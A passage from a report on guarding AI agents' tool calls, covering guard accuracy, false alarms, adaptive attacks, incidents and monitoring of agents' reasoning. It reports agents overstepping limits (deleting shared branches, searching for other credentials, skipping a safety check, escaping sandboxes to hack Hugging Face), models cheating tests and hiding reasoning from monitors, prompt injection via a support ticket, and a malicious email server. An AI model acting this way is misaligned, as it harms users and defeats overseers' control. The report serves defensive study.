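| Suspicious text that the agent handled safely | 79 | 25.7% |
| Clumsy work mistaken for a danger | 64 | 20.8% |
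| Other causes | 30 | 9.8% |
| *Missed harmful cases* | | |
| Malicious intent not recognised | 53 | 19.8% |
| Tool's effects misread, or a malicious tool missed | 47 | 17.5% |
| Breach of authorisation or privacy | 47 | 17.5% |
| Risk spread over several steps | 47 | 17.5% |
| Prompt injection that depends on context | 44 | 16.4% |
| Other causes | 30 | 11.2% |

Missed malicious intent was the most common reason for overlooking a harmful case, but it accounts for only 9.2% of all errors, compared with 23.3% for harmless use of a sensitive tool. The ranking of causes among the missed cases is also uncertain, because only six cases separate the top cause from the next three and the researchers assigned each mistake a single main cause even though several could apply.

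In one of the missed cases, an agent submitted academic work under another person's identity. StepGuard found no injection, data leak or damage to a system, and passed it. Gaps in the training data may explain some of these failures. When the researchers added 1,000 examples of harmful requests, accuracy on the AgentHarm steps rose by 8.3 points.

### What a guard needs to know about ticket 4812

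The prompt for StepGuard asks about the evidence behind a call, the goal it serves, what will happen if it runs, and whether that stays within a legitimate task. When the assistant proposes to send the password-reset email, the answers depend on facts from several places:

| Fact | Source | For this call |
|---|---|---|
| What the worker asked for | Log | A summary of the ticket |
| Where the recipient's address came from | Log | The customer's email |
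| What the message contains | Proposed arguments | A password-reset link |
| What the tool does | Tool definition | Sends a message, possibly outside the company |
| Whether anybody approved the call | Log | No |

A guard with all five facts should block the call, because a request for a summary does not authorise sending a reset link to an outsider. Most of the evidence against the call comes from the log, but the tool definition matters too. If the description read only "Process mail", the guard might mistake the call for harmless filing. A false definition would mislead it in the same way.

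The guard could also act one step earlier, when the agent searches for a password-reset email. The search changes nothing, but it has no obvious connection to summarising a fault report.

The guard's decision can depend on how much history it receives. The guard in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) gets the original request, the full arguments, the input schema, notes on the tool's effects and up to 20 earlier steps. If the assistant read the hostile email 25 steps ago, the text may still be in the assistant's context but not in the guard's. The guard would still have the worker's original request, which asked only for a summary. The guard also blocks the call if its own check crashes or times out, which is safer but means that an outage stops the assistant too.

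A guard can also miss an action because of where it is placed. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) identifies 15 paths by which an agent's actions can take effect, and a gateway checks only the calls that pass through it. If an agent starts a script that opens its own network connection, the gateway can't check that connection.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Suppose the office assistant makes 100,000 calls and 100 of them are harmful. A guard catches 90% of the harmful calls and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It raises 90 correct alerts and 999 false ones, so only 8.3% of its alerts are correct, and ten harmful calls still go through.

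If π is the share of calls that are harmful, r the share of those that the guard catches and f its false-positive rate, then the share of correct alerts is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

When very few calls are harmful (π is tiny), the false positive rate f affects the share of alerts that are correct far more than the detection rate r does. Catching all 100 harmful calls would raise that share only from 8.3% to 9.1%, but cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 47%.

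Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *ToolRosetta*, measured both rates for several guards on AgentDojo steps. They also rewrote the same calls as shell commands, the form in which coding agents often act. Anthropic has published rates for the guard in Claude Code. The next table applies them to the same imaginary 100,000 calls:

| Guard | Harmful calls caught | False-positive rate | Alerts | Correct alerts |
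|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98% | 1% | 1,097 | 8.9% |
| StepGuard | 99% | 4% | 4,095 | 2.4% |
| TS-Guard | 88% | 8% | 8,080 | 1.1% |
| TS-Guard, calls written as shell commands | about 95% | 29% | about 29,000 | 0.3% |
| Claude Code's guard | 83% | 0.4% | 483 | 17% |

These are illustrations rather than forecasts, because AgentDojo's safe steps include some from runs under attack, which are probably harder to judge than ordinary office work, and Anthropic used its own test data. The shell result is worrying for anyone who chooses a guard by its benchmark score, because only the way the call was written changed. However, StepGuard's error rates hardly changed, and a short program that converts the command back to its original form removed the problem for the other guards.

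Anthropic also measured the effect of reasoning inside a guard. The guard model first gives a quick yes or no on each call without reasoning, then reasons about every call it flagged. This second step cut the false-positive rate on 10,000 real calls from 8.5% to 0.4%. But it also raised the share of missed dangerous actions from 6.6% to 17%, in a test with only 52 such actions, so the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the guard identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history.

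The harm a false alarm does depends on what happens next. A few hundred are tolerable if the agent simply tries another approach, but if every alert goes to a person, the useful ones may get lost. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary approval prompts. They stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the guard blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They may have been less careful than real developers because they weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose.

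### Should the guard read the agent's reasoning?

Developers disagree about how much of the agent's text a guard should read:

| Guard | User's request | Agent's reasoning | Tool results |
|---|---|---|---|
| TS-Guard | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Codex's reviewer | Yes | Visible messages only | Relevant ones |
| Chrome's critic | The user's goal | No | No |
| Claude Code's guard | Yes | No | No |

(The row for Codex follows *Codex CLI Auto-Review Internals* (2026), an outside commentator's account.)

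The agent's reasoning can reveal why it wants to make a call, which is the case for showing that reasoning to the guard. If the agent writes that the ticket told it to forward the password-reset email, the guard has strong evidence of an injection.

Anthropic hides the agent's reasoning from the guard because the agent could persuade it to make a bad decision, for example by writing that the user had implicitly approved the action. It hides tool results because hostile text enters through them. The reasoning can also carry hostile text. In the DestructiveMaintenance run, the agent's thought restated the attacker's request as its own task, so a guard that read the thought would have seen the same false premise without the suspicious email around it.

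Anthropic also found that its guard was worse at catching actions the user hadn't authorised when it was given the agent's messages and the tool results. The company gives no figures for this comparison, and because it added both at once, the result doesn't show which one made the guard worse. A version given only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

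Demirkiran and Ernstberger measured the effect of the reasoning by deleting only the thought from each step. On AgentDojo, this lowered Claude Sonnet 5's false alarm rate by 3.2 percentage points, and it caught as many unsafe calls. The thoughts there often repeated the injected instruction, which apparently made harmless calls look suspicious. Three other guards raised more false alarms without the thought: the rate rose by 3.6 points for Llama 4 Maverick, 5.0 for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and 11.9 for AgentDoG. StepGuard's verdicts didn't change.

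In a further test on AgentHarm, removing the thought lowered the share of unsafe calls that Gemini 3.8 Flash caught by 4.4 points, but only when the model also couldn't see the user's request. The thought may therefore mainly stand in for information that the request gives more directly, though the test covered only one model.

None of the thoughts in that experiment were written to fool a guard, so it provides little evidence about persuasion, which is Anthropic's main concern. If a guard can block calls, it currently seems safer to show it the user's request and hide the agent's reasoning. A separate monitor can still check the reasoning for signs of trouble, although an agent's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

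Anthropic acknowledges that hiding tool results prevents the guard from tracing where a value came from. If the worker asks the assistant to reply to the customer, the guard sees an address but can't determine whether it came from the customer's account or from a hostile line in the ticket. The host could solve part of this by giving the guard a short provenance label, such as "recipient copied from an outside email", without the email itself. These studies did not test hiding tool results while providing such labels.

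### Attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) tested published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection using attacks tailored to those defences. The attacks got past most of the defences, including many that had reported very low attack success rates.

The ToolSafe and StepGuard results don't include tests of that kind, and Zheng and colleagues say they did not cover adaptive attackers. Both guards read tool results, so an attacker could try to mislead them by planting text in those results. For example, the customer who wrote ticket 4812 could add a second hostile line, addressed to the guard, saying that the worker had already approved the message.

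Claude Code's guard has gone through tougher testing. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, spent two weeks inserting attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the guard more information, such as whether a code repository was public. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the improved guard caught about half of those the earlier version had missed. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were synthetic, and the published results don't show how the improved guard would perform against a new round aimed at it.

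Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to make 720 prompt-injection attempts against each of several agents. None succeeded against three Claude models with the guard on, but only 0.09% succeeded against the company's latest models with the guard off, so the test could show almost no benefit from the guard. The results for OpenAI's Codex are a better measure of how much a guard helps. When Codex ran GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attempts succeeded with full access and no reviewer, and 5.83% succeeded with the reviewer on. The reviewer therefore cut the success rate by about 69%. OpenAI has since updated the reviewer. The attackers had tuned their texts against an older Claude model, not against either guard.

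## Reports from deployed agents and real incidents

Incident reports can show what happened to real users, but many well-known MCP "incidents" are researchers' demonstrations. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, includes both in its list of "real-world" security issues. In its WhatsApp example, researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp server and to a malicious server of their own. The malicious server offered a harmless tool description at installation and replaced it after the second use, and the agent then exposed the user's messages. Pinning the tool description would have caught the change. Another example, CVE-2025-49596, is a flaw in a program for testing MCP servers, which its developers fixed in version 0.14.1. Both entries describe real security problems, but neither reports a victim.

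### The postmark-mcp package

In September 2025, somebody published an MCP server called postmark-mcp on npm, using the name of the email delivery service Postmark, which had no part in it. Postmark says the publisher built trust over 15 versions. Version 1.0.16 then added code that secretly BCC'd users' emails to an outsider. The server is a real example of the `send_message` tool that delivers each message and also copies it to its developer.

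ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the package's upload to 15 September and version 1.0.16 to 17 September. If both dates are right, trust in the package rested on 15 harmless versions released over only two days.

The package's stated purpose didn't change. ReversingLabs' *postmark-mcp*, a malware report on the later version 1.0.18, still shows the description "Universal Postmark MCP server using official SDK". If the tool definitions also stayed the same, pinning them would not have revealed the change. A hash of the whole package would have changed, but somebody would still have had to read the new code to find out why. A program that compares descriptions with code, like the one Shi and colleagues built for Python servers, would have had a good chance of finding the undeclared copy.

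A company that waited two weeks before installing new versions would also have avoided the malicious release. The public vulnerability record, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), dates from 26 September, nine days after that release. This delay helps only if someone else finds the problem first.

The agent's own log would have shown only the address the worker chose and the result "sent", because the server added the extra recipient after the host had sent the call. Postmark therefore told users to check their email logs, which are kept outside the agent. According to the email company Paubox, the package had 1,643 downloads before its removal. That isn't a count of victims, since one user can download a package several times and never send an email with it.

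The blind copy appeared in neither the log nor the agent's proposed call, so a guard that reads the proposed call would have missed it too. A firewall might also have missed the theft, because if the blind copy was part of the normal request to Postmark, the computer contacted only the expected address. Comparing the recipients of the finished email with those in the agent's call would have exposed the difference.

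### Running the code before approving it

A guard can also look at what a call actually does. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested this for the shell commands that coding agents run. Their program, Caper, works as follows:

1. It saves the current state of the agent's container, an isolated environment with no network access.
2. It runs the command there and records the files it changed, the secrets it read and the connections it attempted.
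3. A language model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request.
4. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves. Otherwise it restores the saved state and tells the agent why.

In 102 of the test tasks, a harmless-looking command started a tool that deleted or overwrote a protected file. Harm occurred in 7.8% of these tasks with Caper, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% with six existing systems. Each task also had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. A guard that checks only the command can't block the harmful version without also blocking the safe one. Caper blocked 1.0% of the safe versions.

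These results are encouraging for hidden damage to local files, but they don't easily apply to postmark-mcp. Nobody can roll back a sent email. With the network off, Caper would report an attempt to contact Postmark, which is what an email tool should do. Caper would need to examine the request's contents to find the extra recipient.

### The Binance theft

In October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, gives the sequence from the company's own report of 3 November:

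1. In June, an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance noticed the malware and gave him a new machine and new passwords, but by then the attackers knew what he did and who his colleagues were.
2. In September, a fake recruiter persuaded another engineer to download a coding test that contained malware.
3. On 20 October, the attackers used this engineer's computer, together with an internal AI tool, to take control of the systems of two wallet developers.
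4. On 29 October, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transfers from Binance's wallets. They emptied five wallets of 233.46 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, within four minutes, and then took other currencies.

The FBI has blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denies this.

The role of AI is easy to exaggerate. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, reports that the engineer in June was trying to install an AI coding tool when he clicked a malicious advertisement and got a tampered copy of Homebrew, an ordinary program for installing software. The infection helped the attackers choose their next target, but the headline makes it sound like the whole cause.

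Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, gave a more careful reading in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. "The new thing here is not that the attacker had AI", he said, but that the victim did. He calls the remaining steps classic, including a poisoned package manager, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, and says none of them required a model. Segal's company sells a system that detects suspicious activity in video calls, so he has a commercial interest in fake interviews, but his list matches the sequence in Binance's report.

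The defence that could have stopped the step on 20 October depends on how the attackers used the AI tool. If they typed requests on the engineer's computer, the tool received what looked like an employee's instructions, with no injected text to detect. A guard that treats the user's messages as evidence of consent would have accepted those requests. Better tool descriptions wouldn't have helped, but a limit in ordinary code could have, for example by denying the AI tool access to other engineers' computers no matter who asked. If the attackers instead planted text for the tool to read, defences against prompt injection would be relevant.

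Defenders had nine days in which a log could have helped. A record of who made each request and which computer it affected could have shown one engineer's account reaching two colleagues' machines, if somebody was monitoring for that. The script on 29 October ran with stolen credentials, so it need not have passed through the AI tool, and a guard on the tool's calls might never have checked it. Requiring a second person's approval inside the signing service would have been a more direct protection.

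After the theft, Binance rebuilt systems and revoked the affected engineers' credentials, as Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist*.

### Agents that exceed their instructions

Some incidents involve no attacker. An entry in the AI Incident Database, which *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) cites, concerns a company called PocketOS, whose production database a Cursor agent reportedly deleted. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such behaviour by its own agents and has published examples adapted from it. They include enough of the call sequence to see where a check could have intervened:

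| Situation | What the agent did | Evidence available before the last call |
|---|---|---|
| A user asked it to "clean up old branches" of a code project | Listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by pattern and issued a delete command | The user had not mentioned the shared server |
| A user said "cancel my job" | Searched the cluster, chose the job with the closest name and tried to delete it | The exact name was the agent's guess |
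| A login failed partway through a task | Searched settings and files for other access tokens | The user had not offered other credentials |
| A safety check stopped a deployment | Tried again with an option that skips the check | The failed check was in the log |

Richer tool definitions would help little in most of these cases, because coding agents often act through a general shell tool whose description can't explain the effects of every possible command. Provenance data would help with the cancelled job by showing the guard that the name came from a search and not from the user. Anthropic says its current guard would block all four actions.

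### Claude Code's automatic approval mode

That guard is part of auto mode, Claude Code's automatic approval feature. Anthropic developed auto mode because people had stopped reading approval prompts. Users accepted 93% of the prompts, and 97% in a later count.

Auto mode allows read-only tools and edits to files inside the project without a check. It sends shell commands, web requests, external tool calls and file changes outside the project to the guard, which receives only the user's messages and the agent's calls. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode hands control back to the user.

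Anthropic reports that the guard had a 0.4% false-positive rate, missed 17% of actions that went beyond the user's wishes, and missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data. The company considers the 17% the most honest of these figures and advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode on critical systems. The false-positive rate comes from one company's engineers, so it may differ for other kinds of work.

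Ji, Li and colleagues tested auto mode independently in April 2026, in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 deliberately varied requests for four maintenance tasks, including branch clean-up and job cancellation. Some requests were vague and some could affect many objects at once. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, which summarises the study, auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far and blocked 19.8% of the others. The reported counts and rates imply this breakdown:

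| Outcome | Actions that went too far | Other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Never reached the guard | 51 | 42 |
| Guard allowed the action | 64 | 47 |
| Guard blocked the action | 27 | 22 |

The 93 actions in the top row were file edits. Auto mode therefore never sent 51 of the 142 excessive actions (36%) to the guard, and even a perfect guard would have missed them. The guard missed 70% of the 91 it did receive.

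These figures are consistent with Anthropic's 17%. A miss rate depends strongly on the mix of requests, and the study concentrated on unclear ones, where consent is hardest to judge. A language model first judged which actions went too far, though people checked its work.

Anthropic has since given the guard more information. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026 and updated in October, the guard now sees whether a project has unsaved work before a command that could discard it runs. The guard should never approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, even at the user's request. These "hard denies" remove the problem of misread consent, but the guard still has to recognise that an action is forbidden.

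Even with these changes, the guard does not check edits inside the project. More people now depend on the guard, because auto mode became the default on several paid plans in August. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists auto mode as the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283.

Anthropic supports the new default partly with data from real sessions. A model graded the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This evidence is useful, but it isn't a controlled comparison, because users chose their own mode and those who approve actions by hand may do riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure the risk of an ordinary session.

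The company's experiment with paid testers is better controlled. The guard blocked 800 dangerous commands that a tester had approved, and testers blocked six that the guard had allowed. Adding these testers as a second check would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to only 89.6%. Willison (2026) welcomed Anthropic's results on prompt injection but asked for more independent confirmation. That seems fair, since Anthropic ran or commissioned the tests behind its decision.

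### What the NSA asks for

In May 2026, the NSA published guidance for organisations that use MCP in sensitive settings. The NSA is concerned that a server the user has already approved can later change what it does, or which data it reads, without a new approval. It doesn't ask for more detailed tool descriptions.

| Subject | What the NSA recommends |
|---|---|
| Tool definitions | Treat tools discovered at run time with caution unless the client can verify their origin or check authorisation; keep an inventory of tools and versions |
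| Arguments and messages | Check arguments against schemas and expected ranges; sign messages and give them expiry times |
| Logs | Record every call with its exact arguments, the identities involved and, where feasible, hashes of the results; connect the logs to existing security monitoring |
| Approvals | No separate recommendation, although the guidance criticises systems that don't support approvals or let a server change without one |

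The missing recommendation on approvals is a weakness, given how many hosts run destructive calls without asking.

Several of the NSA's measures would have failed against postmark-mcp. Signed messages would not have helped because the thief would have been the one signing them, and a log of exact arguments would have recorded only the harmless call. The NSA prefers local servers for private data, but postmark-mcp was a package that users installed. The NSA's advice to review the code of new MCP servers under an organisation's strictest procedure would have been more useful. With an inventory of versions, a company could also have quickly checked whether it was running 1.0.16.

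The logging advice fits the Binance case better, because a record of identities can reveal an employee's account behaving unusually. The principle of least privilege also fits better. The guidance applies it to agents and tools, so each should have only the access its job requires.

### Incidents that nobody reports

Public reports over-represent incidents that people notice. The owner of a deleted database finds out quickly, but the sender of an email sees no sign that it was blind-copied to someone else. Suppose there are 90 secret copies and ten deletions. If people discover and report 10% of the copies and 90% of the deletions, the public record will contain nine of each, although copying was nine times as common.

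Companies also decide what to publish about themselves. Binance investigated its own systems, and Anthropic selected the examples from its own incident log. The company itself may not hear of an incident. Segal points out that an employee who ran malware during a job interview has a reason not to report it, because that means admitting to looking for another job. He has no evidence that this happened at Binance, but he recommends that companies promise in advance not to punish such reports.

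Prevented harm is harder still to count. Anthropic describes a session in which Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The guard blocked and recorded the attempt, but nobody can say whether the report would have done damage or whether an employee would have stopped the upload. If a clearer tool description had kept the agent from proposing the public site, the log would contain no blocked attempt to count. Incident reports therefore tend to show more successes for guards than for tool descriptions, regardless of how much harm each prevents.

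## Studies of intent behind an agent's actions

Reports on the Binance theft do not establish whether the attackers typed requests into the company's AI tool or planted text for it to read. The tool's calls could look the same in either case.

"Intent" covers three questions: what the user wants, whether an outsider has redirected the agent, and whether the agent has an aim of its own. Here, a language model has an aim if it has a stable tendency to choose whichever actions bring about a certain result, even when circumstances change, whether or not it is conscious.

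| Question | Tool descriptions | Logs | Stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the user want? | Show only what the tools can do | Record the request, but not the purpose behind it | Give the agent's guess at the purpose |
| Has an outsider redirected the agent? | May contain the hostile text | Often show the source, if they include provenance | Often mention the hostile instruction |
| Does the agent have its own aim? | Almost no help | Help only if the aim led to different actions | May reveal the aim, omit it or misstate it |

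Tool descriptions help least in judging an agent's intent. A guard needs to know that `send_message` can reach people outside the company, but the description is the same whether the agent is doing honest work, stealing or pursuing its own aim.

### Users, outsiders and the agent itself

Redirection is the easiest of the three to investigate, because the cause is a piece of text that an investigator can remove. Suppose the investigator runs the office assistant on ticket 4812 ten times with the hostile line and ten times without it. If it sends the password-reset email in nine of the first ten runs and none of the others, the line caused the theft. The agent's reasoning may also reveal the cause. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". Such reasoning helps a monitor more than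 it helps the agent, since some models have identified an attack and then complied with it.

A guard has to infer the user's purpose from what the user wrote, and unrecognised malicious intent was the largest cause of the harmful cases that StepGuard missed. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic uses whole conversations to infer intent. After each response, Claude gets a short instruction to assess the conversation's safety. It states whether the user may have asked for something harmful, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review the conversation, and why.

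At a false-positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as possible misuse, and 94% of the most urgent conversations. Since June, the method has also revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. But the detection rates only measure agreement with another classifier, and neither classifier can detect a purpose that the user never mentioned. When harmful conversations are rare, most flags will be false alarms, so a flag can help decide what to review but is weak evidence against a user.

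The aim behind an agent's harmful action can be as ordinary as completing an assigned task. In the summer of 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The models were pursuing a goal the testers had set, but by means nobody had authorised, and the line between that and pursuing an aim of their own is blurry.

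### When different aims produce the same trace

Suppose the company is choosing between two office assistants. One aims to get customers' faults repaired. The other aims to close tickets, which its training rewarded.

With the hostile line removed from ticket 4812, both assistants read the log, find a wrong setting, suggest the correction and confirm that it works. They then tell the customer the fault is fixed and close the ticket. Their calls, arguments and results are identical because repairing the fault is also the way to close the ticket.

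Let h be everything in the context before a step and a the assistant's next output. The two assistants are indistinguishable in this situation if, for every h they can reach,

$$P(a \mid h, \text{repair}) = P(a \mid h, \text{closure}).$$

The tools' replies depend on the calls and not on the aims behind them, so both assistants are equally likely to produce any given trace. For any test of the trace alone, it follows that

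$$P(\text{flag} \mid \text{repair}) = P(\text{flag} \mid \text{closure}).$$

A test that flags 90% of closure-seeking assistants here will also flag 90% of repair-seeking ones. If the company thought there was a 10% chance that its assistant was closure-seeking, it should still think so after the test. A better guard model or a tamper-proof log doesn't change this. If the trace includes written reasoning, the argument applies only if the two kinds of assistant also write matching reasoning.

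When a repair fails, an assistant that aims to fix the fault keeps the ticket open, but one that aims to close the ticket may tell the customer that the fault is fixed.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall a well-known case from game-playing AI. Developers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. Nobody could have told from its successful games whether it was seeking the coin or just running right, but moving the coin distinguishes the two aims.

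### Does security need to know the aim?

Many security defences don't depend on knowing why an agent acted. A ticketing system, for example, could refuse to close any ticket until the repair has passed an automatic test. That rule would stop an assistant from closing a ticket too early, whether it was seeking closures, had honestly misread the log, or was following a hostile instruction. FIDES and the trifecta rule also block calls regardless of why the agent made them.

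Such a rule requires somebody to foresee the harm and tie it to something code can check. A test before closing does not stop an assistant that discourages customers from reporting faults. Knowing the assistant's aim is most valuable for harms like this, which nobody thought to write a rule against.

Longer traces can also help distinguish agents' aims, because agents with different aims rarely behave identically in every situation. Suppose that when a repair has failed, the repair-seeking assistant mistakenly reports success on 1% of tickets and the closure-seeking assistant reports success on 5%. One false message is weak evidence of the assistant's aim. Over 100 such tickets, an alarm set to go off at four false messages would flag about 74% of closure-seeking assistants and 2% of repair-seeking ones. Over 300 tickets, an alarm set at eight would flag about 98% and 1%, respectively.

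This calculation requires someone to check which repairs really failed, and it assumes that the agent's aim stays the same. Arike, Donoway and colleagues warn in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* that an agent's goals can shift gradually with only subtle changes in behaviour. More tickets also don't help distinguish the two aims if they never put them in conflict, so three thousand successful repairs without such a conflict are no more useful than one.

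A harmful task split into harmless-looking calls is a good test of both replies. Suppose a worker asks the assistant for a list of customers whose contracts end soon, then for what each one pays, then for a spreadsheet of both, and finally asks it to send the spreadsheet to a competitor. A sales manager planning renewal offers could make the first three requests word for word. If both people were equally likely to make those requests, no check of the requests and calls could tell them apart before the fourth, and blocking the third would stop legitimate work.

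A confidentiality rule would stop the fourth call regardless of the worker's purpose, as long as the labels follow the data into the spreadsheet and from one session to the next. The rule would fail if the recipient were a business partner who is normally allowed to see such data. A monitor would then need wider context, such as that this worker is not involved in renewals.

Checking longer traces is also only a partial answer. The rules that Kekatos and colleagues ran on recorded traces caught most attacks made of individually harmless calls, but they also flagged many harmless runs. StepGuard missed some cases where risk built up over several steps. If the steps happen on different days, the host has to link them itself.

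Both replies therefore work once the split task produces a visible harmful act or an unusual pattern, but neither can establish the worker's purpose before then. Stopping the last call may be enough to prevent data theft.

### How truthful is written reasoning?

Written reasoning could distinguish the two assistants even when their calls match, if one of them wrote that it only needed the ticket to count as closed. Korbak and colleagues explain why a model might write this down. The transformer, the usual design for language models, can do only a limited amount of step-by-step work before it produces the next piece of text. When a task needs a longer chain of steps, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so the text serves as its working memory. Models may also tend to write out their reasoning when they don't need to.

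The working-memory argument is the stronger of these, but it covers only hard tasks. An agent may need written notes to plan a deception over forty tool calls, but it needs almost no reasoning to falsely tell a customer that a fault is fixed. To catch the simpler lie, a monitor would be relying on the model's habit of writing out its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that written reasoning can look harmless while the incriminating part happens inside the model.

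Models often leave influences out of their stated reasoning, even when they have no reason to hide them. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to questions. Among the cases where a model used a hint, the share in which its reasoning mentioned the hint was often below 20%. An agent could likewise fail to mention that a line in ticket 4812 influenced it. A monitor can therefore treat a stated bad reason as strong evidence of a problem, but the absence of one is only weak evidence of safety.

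Korbak and colleagues called reasoning a useful but fragile signal, and measurements from 2026 support both points. In March, OpenAI tested whether 13 models could change their reasoning on request, for example by avoiding certain words. *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the models could not do so reliably. This was encouraging, because a model that can't control its reasoning will struggle to disguise it.

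By September, monitoring a model's reasoning looked less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model controls its reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The system card, quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, adds that merely telling Astra about a monitor could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, which suggests that the problem may mostly affect tasks that need little reasoning. Its evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes largely from tests in which researchers told the model to do so.

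Anthropic has seen the same trend. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Changes in model design could also weaken the working-memory argument. Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more computation before writing anything. In Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026), experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further.

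Training can also make reasoning more informative. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded models for reasoning that helps to predict what they do next. If X is the request, Z the reasoning and O the output, the quantity they tried to increase is

$$I(O;Z \mid X) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(O \mid X, Z)}{P(O \mid X)}\right].$$

The measure is zero if reading the reasoning doesn't make the output easier to predict. One experiment started with a small model that had learned to cheat on coding tests and hide it from a monitor. The monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating before the new training and 37.4% afterwards, while its false-positive rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Training the model to write more raised detection to just 3.9%, so length wasn't the main cause of the improvement.

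The monitor still missed most of the cheating. Reasoning can also predict an action without revealing the aim behind it. "I'll tell the customer it's fixed and close the ticket" predicts the assistant's next two calls perfectly, but either assistant could write it. Anwar and colleagues found that their training was associated with more faithful reasoning, so the method may also help reveal aims, though its objective doesn't require that.

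### What OpenAI's monitoring revealed

OpenAI has more practical experience with such monitors than most companies because it runs them on its own agents. It monitors every internal run of Astra and similar models in full, including the calls and the written reasoning. It has also added monitoring to all tool-using work that outside customers give Astra.

OpenAI compared Astra with Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for its coding agent Codex. Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. It may have misbehaved less often, the monitor may have caught a smaller share of its bad actions, or both. Astra's reasoning had become less revealing, which could make its bad actions harder to catch for a monitor that relies on reasoning. In OpenAI's separate alignment tests, Astra also stayed within its authority better than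 Sol, so a real improvement is likely, though perhaps a smaller one than the drop in flags.

An agent's reasoning can reveal an intent that is unclear from its actions alone. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), the agents were trying to find out how to get away with cheating on the evaluation, though the break-in alone could look like an attempt to steal data.

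Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, reports that outside investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had access to a message board the agents had used and about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' written reasoning. METR found small falsified passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and couldn't rule out better forgeries, so doubts about the logs' integrity limit what anyone can infer about the agents' aims.

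OpenAI's reasoning monitor wasn't running at the time. The company says the monitor's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This claim is plausible, given how openly the agents seem to have discussed their plans, but it was made with hindsight. It also doesn't show how many false alarms the team would have had to read that day.

### Changing what the model believes about its grader

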